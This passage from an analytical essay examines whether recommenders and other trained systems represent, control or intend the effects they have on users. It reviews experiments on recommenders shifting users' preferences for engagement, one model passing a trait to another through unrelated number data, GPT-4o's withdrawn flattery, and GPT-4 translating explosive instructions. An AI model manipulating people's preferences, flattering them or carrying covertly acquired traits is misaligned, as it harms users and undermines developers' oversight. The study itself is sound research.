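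The remedy, context swapping, did not work in a more realistic setting. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender puts an article at the top for one type of user, that type becomes more interested in the article's topic. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will choose. With population-based training on 20 learners, its accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. Context swapping had no significant effect on the size or speed of these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the site come to have different audiences,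 so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next.

Krueger and colleagues built the environment so that the simulated users would change under any recommender. The experiment shows only that the outer loop can increase the change, and it did so only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. It does not show how often real companies reveal such incentives. A company that runs several versions of a recommender for months and keeps the one with the best figures is doing by hand something similar to what the outer loop does.

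### Estimating and penalising the shift

Hiding an incentive from a learner does not forbid the behaviour it would encourage. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) therefore suggests estimating, before a recommender is released, how it would change its users, and penalising that change during training.

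Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Each user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130°. At every step the recommender shows a selection of items and the user picks one, usually one that fits their current preferences. The user's preferences then move towards ones that will be easier to satisfy, given what the user expects to see in future. The simulation also makes users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there.

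The developer in this experiment sees only what the recommender showed and what people picked, not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 such records, each ten steps long. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and an assumed rule turns those preferences into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices match the real ones. The network can then simulate how a user's preferences would change under an unreleased recommender by treating its own predictions as further history.

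A penalty also needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues used two rough standards, the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. They trained some recommenders to maximise engagement alone, meaning how well the chosen items fit users' actual preferences. They trained others to maximise the sum of engagement, fit with initial preferences and fit with random-feed preferences. Some recommenders, called "myopic", looked only one step ahead, while others used reinforcement learning to maximise the total over time.

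| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty pushed users into one small region of the circle and got the most engagement. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. It could not gain from later changes in their preferences, so the change it caused was presumably a side effect of its choices. The extra change under the long-term recommender therefore roughly measures how much selection added.

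Carroll and colleagues describe the penalty's reduction in engagement as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, to below what the myopic recommender achieved. The penalised recommender unsurprisingly had the highest sum, since they trained it to maximise that sum. Their results for recommenders trained entirely on the network's simulated behaviour are more informative. With the "true" simulated users, the penalised one still scored 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network's estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, so a developer who relied on the network would have ranked the two correctly but underestimated how bad the unpenalised one was.

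Here the neural network represents users' preferences, because it estimates them and the penalty uses the estimates. The recommender might not represent them. It receives only past selections and choices, and these results do not show whether it forms any state that stands for preferences. They also do not show how much recommenders shift preferences in practice, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose users whom a recommender would benefit from changing.

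### A preference that passes through lists of numbers

A system can also acquire a trait that has no bearing on its score. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which one language model picks up a trait from another by training on data that seems unrelated to the trait. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list and trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They trained a control student on lists from a teacher without the instruction, then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

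The effect can be large. In a version about politicians, the control student based on the model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. But van der Weijden and colleagues found that the effect varied a lot. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, the effect was generally weaker when the data consisted of chess moves, and the model Ministral showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images, where the effect grew with the amount of data from the teacher.

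Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to *shared initialisation*, in which teacher and student start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved, which can also give it the teacher's other traits. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, add that the link between owls and particular numbers is probably an accident of the weights, unrelated to meaning. If so, adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student should create more such accidents and strengthen the effect. Adding noise did strengthen it, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

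Subliminal learning does not require shared initialisation, but the effect was usually tiny without it in the small models compared in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). These models differed in their initial weights, in the order of their training data, or in both. Tang, Anand and Paulo counted the runs in which the student named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the initial weights and the data order both differed, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though the largest gain was 61.1 points. In another family, OLMo, models with different initial weights and the same data had a median gain of 3.4 points, more than the 2.1 points for models with the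 same initial weights and different data.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a model by training only a small add-on to its weights, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in its training, and in 0.9% when they did not. But Tang and colleagues observed the effect after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong.

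In these experiments, the student's preference comes with a good score but does not help produce it. The score depends only on how well the student predicts numbers, so a student that predicted them equally well but named a different animal would score the same. Tang and colleagues also studied a method in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Because those words include the names of animals, training partly scores the preference itself. When they removed 43 animal names from the calculation, the effect dropped sharply but did not vanish.

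The teacher very likely represents owls, since its instructions mention them. Nothing suggests that it represents the outcome it helps to cause, which is what the student will later say about owls. What happens inside the student is less clear. Hadley and Gultepe made some teachers favour an animal by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, and the students of these teachers developed a very similar pattern in the same layer. Students of teachers with written instructions named the animal at least as often but had no such pattern. It is also unclear what in the data carries the trait. Numbers drawn at random with the teacher's frequencies preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo.

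### Feeds that change their users

Experiments on real platforms can measure how much a feed changes people, but they usually can't show why training produced a feed that changes them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

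People who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one used the platform more and became more conservative in some of their opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier and colleagues, reports that they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to find the investigations into Trump unacceptable. The experiment detected no effect on partisanship. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which summarises the experiment, adds that there was none on affective polarisation, roughly hostility towards the other political side.

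Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. In an earlier study, researchers working with Meta switched off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election and, as Bocconi University notes, found no measurable change in users' political attitudes. The algorithm might already have changed whom those users followed, in which case turning it off would not reveal its effect.

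Engagement and opinions both changed, but the experiment does not show that X's training favoured conservative posts *because* users who moved to the right spent more time on the platform. The posts may simply have been more gripping, with the change of opinion as a by-product. The experiment also does not show whether the algorithm represents users' politics, or whether anyone at X wanted the shift. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an older experiment with about two million Twitter users, in which the algorithm already amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. That experiment examined what users saw, but not whether their opinions changed.

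If an effect only accompanies engagement, designers may be able to remove it and keep the engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 users, with a browser extension that altered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. Four were designed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. According to the paper's subtitle, polarisation fell "without Sacrificing Engagement". If that result holds up, any polarisation the ordinary feeds produced was not needed to keep people engaged.

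Chat assistants raise the same question, because companies train them partly on people's ratings. Krueger and colleagues warned that a system could get better human feedback by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. But an assistant can also please people without changing what they want, by flattering them, as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 did.

### Does the selecting process control the outcome?

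If the trained system does not control these outcomes, the process that selected it might. Krueger and colleagues write that population-based training gives this selection process, the outer loop, more control over learning than most outer-loop methods do, because it selects weights as well as settings and does so repeatedly during a single run.

The outer loop clearly has difference-making control. Context swapping keeps the table of rewards and each learner's own training the same, and changes only which learner gets the benefit of cooperating. Cooperation then nearly disappears, so whether the learners cooperate depends heavily on how the outer loop compares them.

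It also does better than the ranker on a simple disturbance test. If someone turned a tenth of a cooperating population into steady defectors, the defectors would soon earn −½ per round while the others earned 0, so the outer loop would tend to overwrite the defectors with cooperators. But if someone changed the rewards so that steady defectors earned more, the same process would eliminate the cooperators. The outer loop regulates the score, and regulates cooperation only while cooperation raises the score. Nightly retraining had the same limitation when it seemed to hold the ranker's share at 60%.

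The outer loop also does not clearly represent what it selects. It stores learners and their scores. A high score carries information about whether a learner has been cooperating, but the outer loop would use the score in the same way if something else had raised it. If a state's function determines what it represents, the score represents performance, not cooperation. If we credit the outer loop with a goal, that goal is also a high score, so Shepherd's measure still gives no success rate for cooperation.

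The selection process has even less control over an effect that merely accompanies a good score. Training on lists of numbers changes which animal the student names, but a score that depends only on the numbers stays the same if the student starts naming the wrong animal.

Someone or something also has to set the measure of success that a selection process uses. In the example where policy B starts with 90 clicks, the company could have prevented the shift in tastes by comparing the policies after one week instead of two months. The engineers might have chosen the date for convenience, without knowing that it would determine whether their readers' tastes shifted.

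## How can one tell whether a system represents or aims at an outcome?

Training can favour a ranker that changes its users' tastes without giving it any state that represents those tastes. But some kinds of success might be impossible without such a state, in which case an observer could infer what a system represents from what it can do. Researchers have been proving theorems since 1970 that show when success requires such a state. These theorems have limited application to the ranker because they cover only what matters to an agent's goals.

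### Does good regulation require a model?

The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system and has to make the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimising their entropy. It shows that an optimal regulator need only give one fixed response to each state. Suppose that in some state a regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more predictable, so choosing at random was not optimal. People often cite the theorem for the stronger claim that whatever controls a system must contain a model of it.

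Conant and Ashby interpret the resulting rule, which pairs states with responses, as a model of the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could pair every state with the same response. A doorstop holds a door open in the same way whatever the wind, and we would not say that it contains a model of the wind.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes the internal model principle as a formal version of the same idea for linear control systems (roughly, those in which effects are proportional to causes). Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the principle in 1976. They showed that if a controller receives the error, meaning the gap between the actual value and the target, and eliminates it in the long run even if the properties of the thing it controls change slightly, then the controller must contain a copy of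 the process that generates the disturbances.

A car with cruise control on a long, steady climb needs extra fuel even after it has returned to its set speed and the error is zero. A controller that added fuel only in proportion to the current error would then stop adding it, and the car would slow down again. In practice, the controller keeps supplying the fuel by using a running total of past errors, which stays constant for as long as the slope does. The total carries information about the slope and the controller uses it, so the controller represents the slope, if only crudely.

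The principle links regulation to representation, but only for disturbances that would otherwise move the regulated quantity. The cruise control, for example, needs no state for the outside temperature. The disturbance test showed that the ranker does not hold the share of users who prefer sensational news near any value, so the principle gives no reason to expect the ranker to have a state for that share.

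### What adaptable agents must have learned

More recent theorems start from how well an agent performs its tasks. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and then makes a decision. Richens and Everitt assume that, when told about any of a very wide range of changes to the environment, the agent will do nearly as well as possible without retraining. They prove that the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model of the environment, which specifies what influences what and how strongly. The model becomes exact as the agent's performance approaches the best possible.

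The proof describes how an observer could work out the model. Suppose an agent earns a point whenever it correctly guesses whether a lamp is on. The lamp is normally on with probability *p*, which the observer does not know. He tells the agent that he will force the lamp on with probability *q* and otherwise leave it alone, so the lamp will be on with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. A good agent guesses "off" while this is below one half and "on" once it is above. If the agent changes its guess at *q* = 0.375, then

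*p* = (0.5 − 0.375) ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.2.

The observer has learned from the guesses alone that the lamp is normally on 20% of the time. He can also learn whether the wall switch affects the lamp by repeating the exercise with the switch forced up or down. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition for the general case. The agent has to take into account whatever directly influences its score (its utility), then whatever influences those things, and so on.

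The theorem therefore recovers only variables upstream of the score, and it can miss some of those, such as a variable that changes the score's spread but not its average. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decisions do not alter the part of the environment that affects its score, which would exclude a ranker that changes its users. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version without that assumption.

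If sensational tastes bring in clicks, a ranker that could handle every change in its users without retraining must have learned how the two are connected. It could ignore tastes if they made no difference to clicks. The actual ranker is not very adaptable, because its weights hold only policy B.

### What far-sighted agents must have learned

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns a different competence, the pursuit of goals that take many steps. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal of depth *n* consists of a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose the agent achieves every goal of this depth at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine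 the probability *P* that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a transition happens half the time and an agent succeeds half as often as it could (δ = 0.5), the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.01 for goals of depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

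The proof again relies on the point where a choice changes. For example, a robot has to push a sticky door ten times. Before it starts, someone makes it commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. A competent robot commits to the more likely goal. If it chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 6 and "at most *k*" from 7 upwards, the door must open on about 70% of pushes.

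Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions, trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's error bound was uninformative. Yet the model the researchers recovered from the agents' choices was fairly accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to pursue deeper goals.

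*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of their environment. Nayebi's version, which requires good performance only on average across the goals, shows why an agent cannot do without this knowledge by choosing at random. If one option would succeed 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the worse option with probability *w* loses a fraction 0.75*w* of the success it could have had. An agent that loses at most 15% therefore picks the worse option at most 20% of the time, so an observer can still tell from its choices which option is better.

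Richens and colleagues prove a different result for short-sighted agents, which only have to bring about something in the next step. The choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, put no limits on any of the probabilities. Roughly, a single choice shows at most which action is more likely to succeed, and that is compatible with almost any probability for either. A ranker that always picks the article with the best chance of an immediate click need not have learned how its users will change.

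### What the theorems leave out

Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals tests the difference.

| Result | Must an agent model variables that make no difference to its goals? | What must a short-sighted agent model? |
|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | No | Nothing, since one constant response can be optimal |
| Internal model principle | No, only disturbances that would move the regulated quantity | Nothing, unless it eliminates the error in the long run |
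| Richens and Everitt | No, only variables upstream of its score | What affects its next score, if it adapts to enough changes |
| Richens and colleagues | No, but the theorem assumes goals that concern every state | Nothing |

The theorem about many-step goals is only an apparent exception. It recovers the whole environment because it assumes an agent that is already good at a broad range of goals. If users' tastes are part of the environment's state, those goals include making a user prefer sensational news. Nobody has shown that the ranker can pursue such a goal, and its engineers never gave it one.

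Nayebi proves that when an agent sees only part of its environment, good performance requires a memory that distinguishes histories with different consequences, if the agent's tasks depend on the difference. A far-sighted ranker with goals only about clicks would therefore have to distinguish users who will click differently later, if it came close to the highest possible number of clicks over many months and in many different situations. Tastes are one reason users click differently, so it would probably have to track them to some extent. However, it could treat a reader who loves lurid stories and one who opens them out of habit as the same if they will go on clicking alike.

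Even when these theorems apply, they do not establish representation in the sense used here. Richens and colleagues say they proved that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything about its environment. In principle, the policy could be an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. The table would encode the door's 70%, although no entry would stand for it. The term "world model" covers both a model that the agent uses and one that is only encoded in its policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers apply the term to many kinds of system, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly.

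### Different models behind the same behaviour

Even if a system acts on a causal model, its behaviour may not reveal which one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the system chooses whatever its model implies is best, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in a familiar environment. They then ask what the system would do in an unfamiliar one.

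Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything observers can see. In both, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, and the two models also give the same success rates for patients at each level of blood pressure. Suppose the patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In the first model, treatment 1 then works for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%, while in the second the rates are 40% and 80%. The AI would keep choosing treatment 1 if it had the first model and switch to treatment 0 if it had the second, but its past choices are the same either way.

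Behaviour does narrow the possibilities. In this example, the advantage the AI attributes to treatment 1 must be between −40 and +80 percentage points, whereas without any data it could be anywhere from −100 to +100. Observing the AI in several environments would narrow the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, observers cannot rule out either treatment.

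Two rankers could show the same articles for months even if one has a model in which readers' tastes drive clicks and the other has one in which only headlines do. The company could not tell them apart from its logs. Someone would have to change the environment so that the two models led to different recommendations.

### Would the other policy have done just as well?

Causal definitions of intention use changes of this kind. They start from a diagram of what influences what, including the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it maximises. To find out why the agent chose as it did, one holds some outcome fixed and checks whether the choice would still have been worthwhile.

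Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published a definition of intention in 2018. An agent *intends to influence* a variable if some other policy would have been at least as good as the one it chose, had the variable been guaranteed to turn out as it does under the chosen policy. Other variables may need to be held fixed along with it, but only those that are necessary for the condition to hold. The agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of the variable if it intends to influence the variable, the value can occur under its policy, and no other value that can occur would be better for the agent.

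*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that the last condition causes a problem. Suppose a video recommender maximises watching time and scores highest when users occasionally fall asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep. Yet Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that it intends the watching time from sleeping users, because that is the best outcome, and does not intend the ordinary watching that its choices cause.

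Ward and colleagues therefore drop that condition and apply the test to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. On their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. This gives the expected results for the two bombers. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would have no reason to bomb, but the tactical bomber would still want to destroy his target.

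Some agents have several reasons for an action, none of which is sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, but who would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. Keeping the money would be just as good as giving if she were guaranteed all three benefits either way, but not if she were guaranteed only one. So the definition allows an intended outcome to be part of a larger set, as long as guaranteeing a smaller set within it would not be enough. This excludes Alice's place on the charity's mailing list, which also results from her giving, because guaranteeing the three benefits is enough without it.

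For the ranker, the utility is clicks per 1,000 items, the chosen policy is B and the alternative is A. The ranker intended the shift in tastes, considered as its only reason, if

clicks under B ≤ clicks under A with the share guaranteed to reach 60%.

Policy B earns 130 clicks and policy A normally earns 100. What A would earn with the shift guaranteed depends on where B's extra 30 clicks come from.

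Suppose policy B's extra clicks come from the headlines themselves, which people open whatever their tastes. Policy A shows calmer headlines, so it still earns 100 even if 60% of users are guaranteed to come to prefer sensational news anyway. That is less than B's 130, so the ranker did not intend the shift. Now suppose all the extra clicks come from users whose preferences have changed, because they use the feed more and open more of whatever it shows. With the shift guaranteed, A also earns 130. It is then as good as B, so the ranker intended the shift.

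In a mixed case, the headlines account for 15 of the extra clicks and the change in tastes for the other 15.

| Source of B's extra 30 clicks | Clicks under B | Clicks under A with the shift guaranteed | Did the ranker intend the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headlines | 130 | 100 | No |
| Changed preferences | 130 | 130 | Yes |
| Half from each | 130 | 115 | Yes, as one of two reasons |

The ranker in the last row resembles Alice. Guaranteeing the shift alone gives A 115 clicks, but guaranteeing both the shift and the extra clicks from headlines gives it 130, and neither guarantee is enough alone. So the definition can count an effect as intended even when, as here, training would have favoured the policy without it.

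### The true causal model or the system's own?

All three verdicts use the true causal model, which describes how the company's users really behave. Ward and colleagues' main definition of intention uses the agent's own model, which represents what the agent believes. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. In the true model, hitting the pedestrian is the same event as killing the uncle, which Louis wants to do. In Louis's own model they are different people, so he did not intend to kill the pedestrian.

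If the ranker has a causal model at all, it is something like "these articles lead to these clicks". That model has no variable for preferences to hold at 60%, so the test cannot be run. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model, and the ranker's model does not include the shift in preferences. So even when all the extra clicks come from changed preferences, the ranker did not intend the shift under its own model, although the same test on the true model implies that it did.

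The mismatch can also go the other way. Suppose a ranker has a variable for preferences but mistakenly models sensational tastes as what brings in clicks, when in fact only the headlines do. On its own model, the ranker intends the shift in preferences, though on the true model that shift is a side effect. Similarly, we would say that someone who takes a useless pill to cure a cold intends to have the pill in his stomach.

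To test for intention in the ordinary sense, the right model to use is the agent's own, because intention depends on the reasons for which an agent acts. With the true model, the test measures whether the outcome helps to explain why the policy scores well, which is also worth knowing. Training can exploit such an outcome even if nothing in the system represents it, as the experiments on hidden incentives showed.

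A system's own model is hard to read directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. An observer guarantees the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that this definition is equivalent to the one based on the system's own model if the system chooses an optimal policy after every possible change and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so earns strictly more.

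They apply it to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In one experiment the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that this one did intend to get the coin. (The check is incomplete, as they admit, because it tests the coin as a sufficient reason and not as one of several.)

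The ranker resembles the first agent. If the company guaranteed that 60% of users would prefer sensational news, the ranker would still apply policy B, because its weights are fixed. So on the behavioural definition, it does not intend the shift, wherever the extra clicks come from.

By contrast, the behavioural definition can count the company's retraining process as intending to shift preferences. Suppose that all the extra clicks come from changed preferences, and that the process keeps B only if B gets strictly more clicks than A. If the shift were guaranteed, both policies would get 130 clicks and the process would return to A. Because guaranteeing the shift would change its policy, the process meets the definition. That seems wrong, since the process stores no information about anyone's preferences except what shows up in clicks. Nor does Richens and Everitt's theorem imply that the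 process has a causal model, because the theorem concerns agents that adapt without retraining, and the process found the better policy by trying both. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and think it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent.

Language models raise a further difficulty, because the usual way to guarantee an outcome is to mention it in the prompt, which can also change what the model is responding to. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, but did not stop when the user said "apple", which fits an intention to elicit "banana". In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that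 GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. More plausibly, the extra sentence made GPT-4 treat the text as dangerous.

### Incentives that belong to the task

An *instrumental control incentive*, which Tom Everitt and colleagues defined in 2021, does not depend on what the system believes or why it acts. Suppose an agent could choose how its decision affects one variable separately from everything else that the decision does. If the choice would change the utility of an optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on that variable. (More exactly, this has to be true of every optimal policy.)

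Policy B is optimal for the ranker. To test for an incentive, we keep B's articles but set the share of users who prefer sensational news to 30%, as A would have left it. If B's extra clicks come from the headlines, B still gets 130 clicks, so there is no incentive to control the share. If they come from changed preferences, B falls to 100, so there is an incentive. This test reverses the intention test, which gave A the tastes that B produces.

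Ward and colleagues prove that intentions and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion. The causal diagram must contain a path of arrows from the decision to the outcome and on to the utility. If clicks depend only on the headlines, there is no arrow from tastes to clicks, so the system can have neither an intention to change tastes nor an instrumental incentive to control them. If the path exists, the system may intend the outcome, but whether it does also depends on the model's probabilities and utilities.

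An incentive to cause an outcome can still exist without an intention to cause it. Suppose that changed preferences are worth 30 clicks, but the company has released policy A. The incentive to shift tastes exists because the best policy would benefit from shifting them, but the ranker with policy A leaves the share at 30% and intends no shift. An incentive is a feature of the task, and a ranker with no variable for preferences can face one and even act in line with it.

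Engineers can therefore look for incentives before training, by drawing a causal diagram of the task, which doesn't require inspecting the network. The diagram has no path from the later share to the score if they count only the first week's clicks, but it may have one if they count clicks for two months. The diagram is only as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of their users, and it can't show whether the trained ranker has come to represent tastes.

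### Looking inside the network

The engineers could use probing to test whether the ranker carries information about users' preferences even though nobody wrote in a variable for them. They could survey some users about the news they prefer and train a probe to predict the answers from the ranker's internal activity. If the probe succeeded, the ranker would carry that information.

The probe might only be detecting the ranker's click estimates, which correlate with readers' tastes. A better test would use readers whose clicks don't match their tastes, such as those who prefer calm news but open lurid stories out of habit. If the probe can distinguish these readers from those who have the same click history but do prefer lurid stories, the ranker has information about preferences that its click estimates do not contain.

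The next step is to find out whether the ranker uses the information. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. As Richens and Everitt describe it, the network had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. The engineers could similarly edit the ranker's internal state for an enthusiast to match its state for a habitual clicker and see whether it chose different articles.

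A probe alone is not enough, because it can find information that does not affect the system's output. In the 2025 experiment on image networks that count objects, probes read the count from states whose replacement no longer affected the answer. A probe can also miss a preference that the system has. In Hadley and Gultepe's work on subliminal learning, some student models preferred an animal without having the internal pattern for that preference, so an engineer who looked only for the pattern would have overlooked them.

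Richens and colleagues point out two further problems. Engineers train a probe on labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. Testing a representation by editing it assumes that the network will respond sensibly to the edit, which comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. Their own method uses only the agent's choices, so it needs no labels and works even on systems whose weights are secret. But it can underestimate what an agent knows if the agent has learned a good model but plans badly, and a probe may do better in that case.

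The Othello result also concerns the state of the board at one moment. Richens and colleagues distinguish representing a state from having a predictive model, which represents how actions change the state. A ranker might represent what each user prefers today and use that to choose articles, without representing how the articles will change those preferences.

To show that a ranker aims at the shift, engineers would therefore have to find a state that predicts users' later tastes under each policy and show that this state affects which articles the ranker chooses. They could then run Ward and colleagues' test on the ranker's own model by editing the prediction to read 60% for every policy and checking whether the ranker still preferred B to A.

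## Whose knowledge counts, the system's or the developer's?

Engineers who run such tests learn things about the ranker's effects that the ranker cannot learn. Suppose they survey readers, discover that policy B raises the share who prefer sensational news, and find no state inside the ranker that represents the change. The ranker then causes a change that only the engineers know about. If controlling the share requires knowledge, is the engineers' knowledge enough?

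### Three answers

On the *system view*, the ranker controls the share only if the ranker itself has the knowledge, because control belongs to whatever is doing the controlling. The woman at the locked safe, who doesn't know which way to turn the dial, makes this plausible. If a friend abroad knows the combination but never tells her, she still cannot open the safe on purpose, because the friend's knowledge has no influence on how she turns the dial. Likewise, the engineers' survey has no influence on which articles readers see until somebody acts on it.

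On the *developer view*, the knowledge that counts is the company's, because the ranker is its tool. A surgeon controls an incision in the same way, using her own knowledge to guide the scalpel. A ranker is more complicated than a scalpel, but the company chose it, uses it to get clicks and can replace it. If the company has surveyed its readers and loads policy B because it wants the 60%, it controls the share by means of the ranker, and the ranker doesn't need to represent the share. The weak point in the comparison is that a surgeon knows where the blade will go when she moves her hand, whereas people who train a ranker may not know what it will do.

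The *divided view* treats control and responsibility separately. Causal control needs no knowledge, because the choice between policies A and B moves the share whether or not anyone knows it. Blaming someone for the shift, however, depends on what they knew or should have known. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, list three conditions for blame that they think philosophers widely accept. An agent is to blame only if it is a moral agent, performed the action or caused the consequence, and knew or should have known that the action was wrong or had unacceptable consequences. A party can therefore cause an outcome without meeting the knowledge condition.

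This view seems the most promising, but both halves need qualifying. Using control on purpose requires some information about means, as the case of the company with two unlabeled files showed. Some philosophers also think that one kind of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew.

### Machines that nobody can predict

The developer view is harder to defend for machines that keep learning while they operate. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fully predict how such a machine will behave, so neither its makers nor its users have enough control to be fairly blamed for what it does, and the machine is not a fit target for blame either. He called this the responsibility gap.

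Nightly retraining of the ranker is a modest example, since the ranker may come to favor a kind of story that nobody at the company chose or expected. The engineers approved the training procedure but not this result.

People have drawn opposite practical conclusions from the supposed gap. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, Matthias thought we cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle the tasks we need done. In 2007, Robert Sparrow concluded that we might have to refrain from using autonomous weapons.

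Matthias moves rather quickly from the claim that a system's behaviour is unpredictable to the conclusion that its developer is blameless. The owner of a bad-tempered dog cannot predict whom it will bite, or when, but he may know enough to keep it on a lead. Similarly, an engineer who cannot predict which stories a ranker will favour may know enough to watch what happens to its readers.

### Tracking and tracing

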